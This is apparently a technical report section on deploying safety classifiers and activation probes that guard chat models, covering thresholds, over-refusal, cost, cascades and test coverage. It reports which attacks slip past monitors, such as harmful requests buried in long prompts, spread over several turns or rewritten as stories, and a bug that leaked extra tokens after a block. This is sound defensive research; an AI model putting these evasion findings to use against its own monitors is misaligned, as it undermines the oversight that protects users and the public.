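One solution is to take the harmless and harmful examples from different places. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's follow-up to the paper by Sharma and colleagues. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in a large body of ordinary chat. They then ran the classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges, none of them used in training, in which red-teamers had tried to extract information about weapons. At that threshold, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best version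 of one very small classifier. This is close to a miss rate at a fixed refusal rate, though only for a fixed collection of attacks.

Classifiers that score an answer while the model is writing it have many chances to raise a false alarm. In Sharma and colleagues' system, a score above the threshold at any token permanently stops the answer. If each token of a harmless 1,000-token answer had an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, the classifier would stop about 1% of such answers. Errors on neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but a long answer still carries more risk than a short one. Cunningham and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging the scores of 16 consecutive tokens during training and using a running average in deployment, so that one high-scoring token can't trigger a block. Whatever the method, the operator has to measure the false-positive rate per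 exchange, because users experience whole answers.

### From a public corpus to shadow deployment

Before launch, an operator can set a provisional threshold on public data such as WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that Anthropic's researchers used as ordinary chat. To get a refusal rate of 0.1%, the operator would score the whole collection and set the threshold so that only 1 conversation in 1,000 exceeds it. Very few people in a general collection ask how to make a chemical weapon, so nearly all of these refusals are presumably mistakes, and 0.1% is a fair estimate of the false-positive rate on that collection. Because WildChat is public, outsiders can repeat the procedure and compare open classifiers at the same refusal rate.

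The operator's own users will differ from the people in WildChat. They may write in other languages, paste in longer documents or work in a laboratory. Shadow deployment addresses this by running the classifier on live traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them. A typical trial might go as follows:

1. The classifier scores every exchange, and the operator stores the scores. Users notice nothing.
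2. The operator calculates from the stored scores what share of traffic each possible threshold would flag.
3. Reviewers label a sample of the exchanges above each candidate threshold, which gives an estimate of precision.
4. The operator breaks the flags down by language, product and subject, to find groups of users whom the classifier would block unusually often.

Recall is much harder to measure this way. In the worked example, the classifier misses 1,000 harmful exchanges a day among the more than 9 million it doesn't flag. Reviewers who drew unflagged exchanges at random would have to read about a million to find 100 misses. Operators therefore estimate recall mostly on harmful examples they have collected or generated, and the estimate is only as good as those examples. A shadow deployment also can't show how people respond to being blocked, because it doesn't block anyone.

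### Anthropic's production figures

Anthropic has published refusal rates for several versions of its weapons classifiers. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The guarded system refused more than 95% of a held-out set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues ran a later system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

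The later paper also compares four systems, including one that it calls "last generation". The table adds the 2025 result.

| System | Design | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 | Separate classifiers for prompt and response, with rules on chemical weapons | Increase of 0.38 percentage points |
| "Last generation" | Separate classifiers for prompt and response, with rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.073% |
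| Exchange classifier | One classifier that reads the response together with the prompt | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | A cheap classifier, followed by a costlier one for suspicious exchanges | 0.036% |
| Final system | A cascade whose first stage reads the chat model's internal activations | 0.050% |

The 0.073% and 0.38% figures almost certainly belong to different classifiers. The "last generation" system has the same two-part design as the 2025 one, but Cunningham and colleagues trained it on a broader set of rules, used a smaller model for the responses, and set its threshold at 0.1% refusals on WildChat. The measures also differ, because an increase in refusals leaves out exchanges the chat model would have refused anyway, while a flag rate includes them.

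The amount of progress depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues emphasize that the refusal rate fell more than sevenfold, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the final system refuses about a third less than the "last generation" system in their table, and slightly more than the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade. Most of the fall therefore came before the new architecture, probably from different training and thresholds. The final system's main advantages over the others in the table are cost and robustness.

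The table also shows why a public corpus can't replace a shadow deployment. The "last generation" system and the exchange classifier both refused 0.1% of WildChat, but on production traffic one refused almost twice as often as the other.

None of these numbers is a false-positive rate. A flag rate counts right and wrong flags together:

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

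When harm is rare, a flag rate of 0.05% means that the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%, but precision, the share of flags that are correct, could be almost anything. With a recall of 90%, precision would be 1.8% if 1 query in 100,000 were harmful, 18% if it were 1 in 10,000, and 90% if it were 1 in 2,000. A low flag rate can also mean that the classifier misses a lot of harm. At the worked example's prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a classifier that flagged only 0.05% of traffic would miss at least half of the harmful exchanges, even if every flag were correct. Requests for help with weapons are presumably much rarer than that, but outsiders would need the prevalence, or a reviewed sample of the flags, to estimate precision.

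### Offline and online precision

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that is meant to find new images of child sexual abuse. Services detect known images by hash matching, which compares an upload with digital fingerprints of material that investigators have already verified. OpenAI's model card (2026) divides the classifier's evaluation into offline and online parts and includes a section on how to understand precision in the online part. ROOST, which makes a free review tool that works with the classifier, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI explains there why precision on a held-out test set can look very different from precision on real traffic.

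Offline evaluation uses a fixed set of images with known labels. OpenAI could build one because the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main American reporting line, gave it controlled access to data from past cases. Such a set can be used to measure recall, but the precision measured on it depends on the mix of images its makers chose. In online evaluation, the classifier runs on production images and people review what it flags. This measures precision on the operator's own traffic but doesn't count the abusive images the classifier missed.

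The Uruguayan newspaper El Observador reports in *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* that reviewers confirmed 72% of the flags on production images as novel abuse material. The other 28% may not all be harmless, since the figure counts only novel material. Another service shouldn't expect the same precision. If abusive images were ten times rarer there and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 20%.

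OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports 48% fewer images to review for roughly the same number of abusive images found, with each flagged image about twice as likely to show abuse. These claims are consistent, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags makes precision 1.9 times as high. *OpenAI 推出儿童性虐待内容检测工具，加强儿童网络安全防护*, from the Chinese site IT之家, instead describes the 48% as a cut in wrongly flagged images. That cut would nearly double precision only if almost all of the old tool's flags had been wrong, in which case the new precision would also be very low. IT之家 adds that one in four flagged cases led to a ban at invideo AI, a company that tested the classifier. This rate isn't an estimate of precision, because it also depends on the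 company's rules and evidence.

In offline tests, the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). A single average would have hidden this gap. If the test set resembles real cases, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these images but also cause more false alarms. An operator can weigh that choice only if it knows about the gap, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that other makers of such classifiers publish no model cards. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that without this information, safety teams set thresholds incorrectly and send human reviewers to the wrong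 places.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, an increase of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate means 38,000 more refusals daily, and a refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000. Anthropic's own researchers have judged differently how much is acceptable. Sharma and colleagues presented the 0.38-point increase as compatible with practical deployment, but a year later Cunningham and colleagues wrote that this increase and the computation required had limited the system's viability.

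A low average flag rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. Suppose that questions about chemistry and biology make up 1% of traffic and that all of a weapons classifier's flags fall on them. An overall flag rate of 0.05% then means that the classifier flags 5% of those questions, and a chemistry student might get several refusals a week. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, a small activation-based classifier flagged more harmless scientific requests than conventional classifiers did at the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. Operators should therefore measure refusals separately on harmless questions from the fields their policy touches.

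Benchmarks made up mainly of unsafe items are unsuited to setting a blocking threshold, so Wang and colleagues added separate tests. One uses ordinary questions from general-purpose benchmarks. Another pairs common jailbreak phrases, such as an instruction to read an activity from the bottom of an image and list its steps, with innocent pictures, sound or video. A third replaces the content with a blank image, a silent clip or filler text. Nothing in the last two sets is harmful, so every flag is an error. They found that existing classifiers made many such errors. Classifiers that react to the phrasing of known attacks can score well on a jailbreak benchmark and still block harmless requests with similar wording.

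### Error costs and score calibration

The right threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If *p* is the probability that a message is harmful, *M* is how bad it is to let a harmful message through, and *F* is how bad it is to block a harmless one, then blocking is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). The service should block messages with *p* above 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and above 1% if letting a harmful message through is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

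Nobody can measure the harm from a classifier's errors exactly, but it clearly differs between categories. A missed swear word does little damage on a service for adults, whereas a missed image of child abuse harms the child again each time someone views it. Wrongly blocking a message about self-harm may cut off a person who is looking for help. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need detailed and reliable answers to the great majority of questions in a long process. On this view, a single missed answer matters less than a method that gets past the classifier every time, so the operator needs to know more than the classifier's recall on separate messages.

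The consequences of an error also depend on the action, so a flag that only leads to a second check can have a lower threshold than a block. In their two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, and applied the 0.1% refusal limit on WildChat only to the second stage.

False positives from separate categories also add up. If a service has ten categories, each with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and the false alarms don't overlap, it will wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless traffic. An operator can first set a limit on the total false-positive rate and then divide it among the categories, allowing a higher rate where a miss would do the most harm.

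The cost rule works only if the classifier's score is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 80% of messages that score 0.8 are harmful. Calibration on a benchmark doesn't carry over to traffic with a different prevalence of harm. To correct for this, an operator converts the score to odds and multiplies by the ratio of the new odds of harm to the old. On a balanced test set, a calibrated score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the odds of harm before looking at the message are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 19 to 999, a probability of about 1.9%. A score of 0.999 corrects to a probability of 50%.

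The correction assumes that harmful and harmless messages are otherwise like those in the test set. The operator can check this by grouping a labelled sample of its traffic by score and comparing the predicted share of harmful messages in each group with the actual share. Classifiers that read the policy at run time may need this check for every policy, because a score of 0.9 under one policy may not correspond to the same probability of harm as 0.9 under another.

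## Meeting cost and latency limits

Researchers usually run a classifier once over a few thousand test items, so they can mostly ignore how much computation it needs. A deployed service runs it on every exchange. As a rough rule, a language model needs two arithmetic operations per parameter to process one token. An 8-billion-parameter classifier that reads everything an 80-billion-parameter chat model reads and writes therefore adds about 10% to the computation, assuming both models use all their parameters on every token. The same classifier would double the computation for an 8-billion-parameter chat model.

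Real exchanges are also much longer than most benchmark prompts. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and found an average of 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. At 10 million exchanges a day, a classifier would have to read about 200 billion tokens, 97% of them input. Multiplying these averages by Anthropic's public prices for each model, the team estimated that two classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimate assumes that the classifiers don't reprocess their fixed instructions each time, so the actual cost could be higher.

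Classifiers that reason before they answer cost more to run because they generate text as well as process it. When Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to reason about the input and then the output, it generated an average of 233 tokens for the input and 250 for the output. Together, these are about four-fifths the length of the chat model's average answer.

Classification also adds delay. A service that waits for a verdict on the prompt before it starts to answer adds the whole classification time to the user's wait. A small prompt classifier can avoid this by running alongside the chat model, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. A service that holds back the answer until a classifier has read all of it can't show text as the chat model writes it. To do that, it needs a classifier that can judge an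 unfinished answer.

### Scoring a response as it streams

The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built gives a new score after every token. They took a language model and added a value head, a small layer that turns the model's internal state at each token into a single number. The training label *y* applies to the whole response, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. After *t* tokens, the classifier gives a probability *p*<sub>t</sub> that the complete response will be harmful. Training minimises

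*L* = λ*L*<sub>next</sub> + Σ<sub>t</sub> BCE(*y*, *p*<sub>t</sub>)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log *p*<sub>t</sub> for a harmful response and −log(1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>) for a harmless one. It is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. *L*<sub>next</sub> is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, and λ sets its weight. Sharma and colleagues include it as a regulariser to limit how much classification training can distort the underlying model.

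In deployment, the decision to stop a response is final, because the user doesn't see the rest and later tokens can't lower the score. Suppose four tokens of a harmless answer score 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.8, the answer ends at the third token, even though the fourth would have scored only 0.3.

To match this, the team trained the classifier on the highest score so far. In the example, the four scores become 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so the loss penalises the false alarm at the third token and again at the fourth. This improved performance but could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects the update. The team therefore mixed the two kinds of score:

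*p*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − ω) × (score at token *t*) + ω × (highest score up to token *t*)

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, so the classifier learns from every token at first and gradually shifts to learning under deployment conditions.

A streaming classifier can also stop an answer too late, after the user has read the harmful part. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts. They cut off each blocked response at the token where the output classifier's score first crossed the threshold, then asked a language model whether the text up to that point was already harmful. It judged 117 of these shortened responses harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts. The software around the classifier must also stop the output quickly. During red-teaming, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had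 flagged a response.

### Judging the response together with the prompt

An output classifier that reads only the response takes little compute, but it can miss harm that depends on the prompt. For example, a user can tell the chat model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", and the answer then looks like a recipe. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, addresses this with an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the response in small batches of tokens as the chat model writes it, always with the prompt as context. The software stores the classifier's intermediate results for the prompt, so the classifier doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for every batch.

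The team found that its existing prompt classifier worked well on whole exchanges without special training. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt as with separate classifiers. But the safeguards cost about 50% more to run, because they now used a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, instead of a smaller one, to read the responses.

The 50% increase is surprisingly large, because responses made up only 3% of the tokens in the 2025 Claude.ai sample. If every token cost the same, using a larger model for responses should have added little. Processing a response in many small batches probably costs far more per token than processing a prompt in one pass. The mix of traffic may also have differed from that sample. The paper doesn't break down the cost, so an operator with short prompts and long answers can't assume its own increase would be 50%.

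### Cascades

Most exchanges are plainly harmless, and a service can save money by not giving them all the same scrutiny. In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a costlier one. If the cheap classifier costs *c*<sub>1</sub> per exchange, the costlier one costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, and the first escalates a share *p* of the traffic, the expected cost per exchange is

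*c*<sub>1</sub> + *p* × *c*<sub>2</sub>

In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the first stage is an internal model that costs about a third as much as the second, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage escalates about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange it checks, the cascade costs an average of 0.33 + 0.10, or about 0.43 units per exchange. The first stage accounts for 77% of that cost, which is the share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

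Escalating less would therefore save little. Even if the first stage never escalated anything, the total cost would fall only from 0.43 to 0.33. Halving the cost of the first stage would reduce the total to 0.27 with the same number of escalations.

The full cascade cost 5.4 times less than the earlier exchange classifier, but much of the saving came from a newer model and faster software. The updated second-stage classifier alone cost three times less than the earlier classifier. Adding the first stage therefore cut the cost by a further factor of about 1.8, less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts. The published inputs are approximate, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

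A cascade also adds a way to miss harmful exchanges, because any that the first stage wrongly clears never reach the second. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, overall recall is 85.5%. Anthropic keeps its first threshold low for this reason, even though this sends more exchanges to the second stage.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its stronger classifier alone. They think the two classifiers made different mistakes, so the weaker first classifier removed many of the second's false alarms and few of its correct flags. They warn that this result, measured on a fixed test set, might not hold under deliberate attack, because if an attacker can reliably fool the weak classifier, their inputs never reach the strong one.

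In Anthropic's cascade, the 10% of exchanges that are escalated take longer because they go through two classifiers, while the rest don't wait for the second. The escalation rate depends on the users. A laboratory whose staff constantly ask about toxins could send half of its traffic to the second stage. At that rate, Anthropic's cascade would cost 0.83 units per exchange, nearly twice its cost at 10%.

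### Topic classifiers before a reasoning model

OpenAI's fast classifiers for biology and self-harm, which determine what its Safety Reasoner reviews, also form a cascade. They detect a topic, whereas Anthropic's first stage detects signs of a jailbreak or a harmful request. A topic is easier to define, and an attacker has to disguise the whole subject to avoid the second stage. But every ordinary question on the topic also matches. If 3% of a service's messages concerned biology, a topic classifier with perfect recall would escalate at least 3% of all messages, nearly all of them harmless.

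Those escalations use a lot of compute because the second stage writes out its reasoning. OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of total compute to safety reasoning in some recent launches, but hasn't said what a typical launch uses. Anthropic's 23.7% is an addition to the cost of the chat model. Expressed the same way, OpenAI's 16% is an addition of about 19%. The two figures still aren't directly comparable, since Anthropic estimated its own from prices and the classifiers cover different harms.

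OpenAI uses relatively large amounts of this compute on newly launched models, which often start under stricter policies. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks the output step by step and can block it before it is finished. When OpenAI runs the check asynchronously instead, it avoids the delay but still uses the compute.

### Activation probes

The cost of Anthropic's first cascade came mostly from its first stage, which had to process every exchange from scratch. The chat model has already processed the same text. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the model needs to write its answer. An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads these numbers. The simplest kind is linear:

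*p*<sub>t</sub> = σ(*w* · *a*<sub>t</sub> + *b*)

Here *a*<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations at token *t*. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight in *w*, sums the results and adds a constant *b*. The function σ converts this raw score to a probability.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate how little compute a probe needs with a chat model that has 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads all of these activations needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

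Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already tested probes on models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They trained all their classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for help with biological weapons. Their best low-compute probe performed better than a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the chat model, and worse than one that used 9%. They also tried retraining only the last layer of a copy of the chat model, which reuses the computation of all the earlier layers. This did about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the chat model. They put the compute at 4.25% for the retrained layer and 0.1% for the probe, but these figures are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret.

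#### Training a probe on whole conversations

A linear probe is simple to run but harder to train for live text, because the labels apply to whole exchanges while the probe has to score every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to discuss weapons. If every token carries the label of its conversation, the shared opening is labeled harmful once and harmless once. The loss is then lowest when the probe gives the opening a 50% probability of being harmful.

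Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes. They first replaced the raw score at each token with an average over the last *M* tokens:

*z*<sub>t</sub> = (1/*M*) × Σ<sub>k</sub>(*w* · *a*<sub>t−k</sub> + *b*), with *k* running from 0 to *M* − 1

Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens made the probe worse. The deployed software uses a running average so that it has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

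The other change was to give each position in the conversation a different weight in the loss:

*L* = Σ<sub>t</sub> *v*<sub>t</sub> × BCE(*y*, σ(*z*<sub>t</sub>)), where *v*<sub>t</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>t</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>s</sub> exp(*z*<sub>s</sub>/τ)

The weights *v*<sub>t</sub> sum to 1, with most of the weight on the highest-scoring positions. The setting τ controls how concentrated the weight is on those positions, and the team used τ = 1.

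In a conversation with only three positions, whose smoothed scores are −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. If the conversation is harmful, the loss is only about 0.06, because the last score is high and the low scores for the opening add almost nothing to the loss. With equal weights, the loss would be about 2.7, and training would push the probe to flag the opening too. If the conversation is harmless, the weighted loss is about 3.0, so training heavily penalises even one confident false alarm. This suits streaming, where one false alarm is enough to end an answer.

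Each change helped on its own, and the two together worked best. The resulting probe read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's fixed collection of red-team exchanges, it let fewer attacks through than the extra-small classifier that had been the cascade's first stage, and almost matched the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The team trained it on about a quarter of the available data because more data didn't improve it.

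#### Combining a probe with a classifier

Averaging the raw scores of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier worked better than using either alone or averaging two separate classifiers, even though a second classifier takes far more compute than the probe. On the red-team exchanges, the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, so the probe and the Haiku classifier could correct more of each other's mistakes. The team chose the best weights for each pair on the same data it used for the comparison, so the results are slightly optimistic. For the probe and the Haiku classifier, equal weights did nearly as well.

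The final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, puts the probe first. If the probe's score is below a threshold, the conversation continues and no other classifier reads it. Otherwise the Haiku 4.5 classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the raw scores:

*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 × *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 × *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is −0.25, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. The classifier alone would give about 5%. In an ordinary cascade, the first stage's score has no further effect after escalation, but here it carries slightly more than half the weight in the final score.

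On production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the formula for a cascade reduces to about 0.055 × *c*<sub>2</sub>, an 18-fold saving over running the Haiku classifier on every exchange. The paper also reports a 100-fold saving over the same classifier, along with better robustness, but that figure comes from the fixed collection of exchanges.

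### Anthropic's four systems compared

The table gives the computing cost of the four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with the "last generation" system as 100%.

| System | How it screens traffic | Cost relative to "last generation" |
|---|---|---|
| "Last generation" | A classifier for the prompt and a smaller one for the response | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% |
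| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier on everything, a larger one on about 10% | 27.8% |
| Final system | A probe on everything, a classifier on about 5.5% | 3.5% |

The final system costs about 40 times less than the exchange classifier and 8 times less than the two-stage cascade. The 40-fold saving includes the threefold saving from the newer model and software, so the architecture alone accounts for a factor of about 14. The final system was also the most robust of the four in Anthropic's red-teaming.

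None of these percentages measures how much a safeguard adds to the cost of the chat model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts that added cost at 23.7% for the original 2025 system, estimated for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and roughly 1% for the new one, if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The same safeguard adds a smaller percentage to an expensive model than to a cheap one, so an operator with a small, cheap chat model should expect more than 1%, even with an identical design.

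### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has independently put probes into production. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and say that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini. Their experiments cover prompts but not responses, and the probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

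The main difficulty was long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories, and an attacker can put a short harmful request inside a prompt that long. A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt misses the request, because 50 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contribute less than 0.01% of the average. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, had nearly the same problem.

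Kramár and colleagues proposed a design called MultiMax. A small neural network first transforms the activations at each token *j* into a shorter list of numbers *y*<sub>j</sub>. Several "heads", each with its own learned weights *v*<sub>h</sub>, then score every token, and the probe adds up the highest score from each head:

*f* = Σ<sub>h</sub> max<sub>j</sub>(*v*<sub>h</sub> · *y*<sub>j</sub>)

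Harmless text around the request can no longer dilute the score. But a long prompt can contain up to a million tokens, any of which could mislead a head, and plain MultiMax wrongly flagged many long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the team's preferred probe takes a weighted average over each window of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so a few suspicious tokens in a row are enough to flag a prompt, but a single one usually isn't.

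| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention with 10-token windows (preferred) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in its training data | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The last row shows that an ordinary attention probe can handle long prompts if it trains on them. The other probes in the table trained only on short prompts. Activations for million-token prompts don't fit in the training hardware's memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. Google needed cheap training because it was comparing many designs, including about 2,500 that an automated search program wrote and tested. An operator that trains one probe a year might accept the extra cost.

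The preferred probe also flagged 0.7% of short harmless prompts. That is far too many for automatic blocking on a large service, although these were coding requests, which resemble cyberattacks more than most traffic does. Google's solution is a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. Only prompts in between go to a language model, which classifies them using a fixed set of instructions. Anthropic's system, by contrast, sends even the most suspicious exchanges to its second stage.

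To choose thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They then reassign prompts to the probe, working inward from both ends of its score range and always taking next the prompts that add the least error per call saved. Each step gives a pair of thresholds with a known cost and error rate, and operators can pick the pair that fits their budget. If the budget falls between the costs of two pairs, the system could switch between them at random. Kramár and colleagues caution against this for detecting misuse, because an attacker could resend a blocked prompt until it got through by chance.

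With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower average error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The exact saving is uncertain because the paper gives two figures for the share of prompts that the best cascade sends to Flash, 8% and about 3%. If all prompts cost the same, these rates would give savings of about 12-fold and 33-fold, so a 50-fold saving requires the escalated prompts to be shorter than average or the escalation rate to be even lower. The error bars are also wide enough that the cascade's accuracy advantage could be due to chance. The cost saving is much better supported, because even the 8% rate avoids more than 90% of calls to Flash.

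Using the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage cost more and gave worse results at every budget. Sending more prompts to the language model stopped helping beyond a certain point, because the probe was right about some prompts that the language model got wrong.

### Access to the guarded model

A probe needs the activations of the model it guards. Anthropic and Google can read these because they run their own models. A developer who uses a closed chat model through an online service receives only its text, sometimes with a few probabilities, so they can't attach a probe. The developer could run an open model over the same conversation and probe that instead, but would have to pay for the extra computation that probes are meant to avoid.

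Most open moderation classifiers are separate models that read text, partly because anyone can put one in front of any chat model. A 0.8-billion-parameter classifier is cheap enough for many services and can serve as either stage of a cascade. A probe's weights, in contrast, fit the activations of one chat model, so an operator generally has to train a new probe when it replaces that model.

Developers who host an open-weight chat model can use the same methods as the large companies, but they first have to decide how many layers to read. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues got the best results by reading all layers, but saving that many activations to disk and loading them took far longer than recomputing them during training. Kramár and colleagues read one layer, so they could store its activations once and test new probes quickly on much smaller machines.

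Outsiders can't reproduce either company's cost figures, because the chat models and the traffic are private, but they can test the designs. Kramár and colleagues repeated their comparison on Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, using public datasets on subjects such as ethics, truthfulness and news topics. The training and test texts in this comparison came from the same sources, and the ordinary attention probe did as well as the more elaborate designs. A developer whose test set contains only short prompts like those in the training data would have no reason to choose the 10-token windows, and would discover the 87.9% miss rate only after users pasted in whole repositories.

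## Checking what the test suites cover

A test suite can reveal a weakness only under the conditions its items represent. Google's team learned that the ordinary attention probe missed most attacks buried in long text only because its tests included prompts of about 900,000 tokens. In a coverage audit, the operator lists the conditions the service will meet and marks which ones have test items, to find gaps before users do. The operator counts harmful and harmless items separately because harmful items measure recall and harmless ones measure the false-positive rate.

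### Listing the conditions

Suppose a bank in Singapore plans a chat assistant that answers questions from the bank's own documents and can transfer money. The bank has chosen an open classifier whose makers tested it on public sets of short English prompts. Its audit might look like this:

| Condition | What the service will meet | Harmful test items | Harmless test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm category | Mostly fraud, some self-harm and threats | Many on violence and hate, few on fraud | Some |
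| Language | Singlish, Chinese, Malay, Tamil | English only | English only |
| Subject | Finance | None | None |
| Length | One-line questions, pasted contracts | Short only | Short only |
| Turns | Often five or more | One only | One only |
| Retrieved documents | In most prompts | None | None |
| Tool use | Balance checks, transfers | None | None |
| Image or audio | Photos of letters and receipts | None | None |
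| Harmless look-alikes | Questions about how scams work | Not applicable | A few |

An empty cell means that nobody has checked how the classifier performs there, not that it will fail. Even when a row is filled, some combinations of conditions can be untested. For example, a suite might include long English prompts and short Tamil prompts but no long Tamil prompts.

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed list of how the input to a classifier can vary: whose behaviour the classifier judges, how many turns and agents are involved, how much of the context the classifier sees, whether the input includes a written policy, and how the software lays out the text. Layout matters because a classifier trained on chat transcripts may not work well on a tool log, even if both record the same events.

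Outsiders can do much of this audit from a paper or model card, because they need only the list of test sets, what each contains and how many items it has.

### How Google divided its data

The operator should also record what it has used each item for. Kramár and colleagues published such a record for their cyberattack probes. They fitted the probes on training data, used validation data to choose the threshold and the best of 100 training runs, and measured the result on test data. No prompt appears in more than one of the three sets. The table also gives their preferred probe's error rate on each test condition, which is the miss rate for attacks and the false-positive rate for harmless prompts.

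| Condition | Training | Validation | Test | Error in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.7% |
| Short harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes | 6.7% |
| Harmless security conversations | Yes | No | Yes | 11.5% |
| Long harmless prompts | No | No | Yes | 1.2% |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Yes | No | Yes | 26.3% |
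| Attacks in long prompts | No | No | Yes | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | No | No | Yes | 42.5% |

Four conditions appear only in the final test. They show how the probe handles distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a classifier and the data it receives in use. The team also varied the data source within a condition. The short harmless prompts for training include traffic from one Google product, while validation and testing used traffic from another. The team used that second product's non-coding prompts for validation and its coding prompts for testing.

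An operator can fill an empty cell without waiting for real examples, as Google did with long prompts. Its team added whole code repositories on related subjects to short coding questions until the prompts were near Gemini's length limit. For the attacks, it placed a short harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. The harmless security questions include requests to explain famous breaches, which use much of the same vocabulary as an attack.

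A condition can be new to the probe and still be easy. The preferred probe missed only 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, which it had never trained on, but it missed 26.3% of the multi-turn attacks even though it had trained on synthetic ones. Multi-turn and rewritten attacks are probably harder in themselves, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the prompts from written instructions without probe training, also missed more of them (13.5% and 20.7%) than of the short attacks (8.6%).

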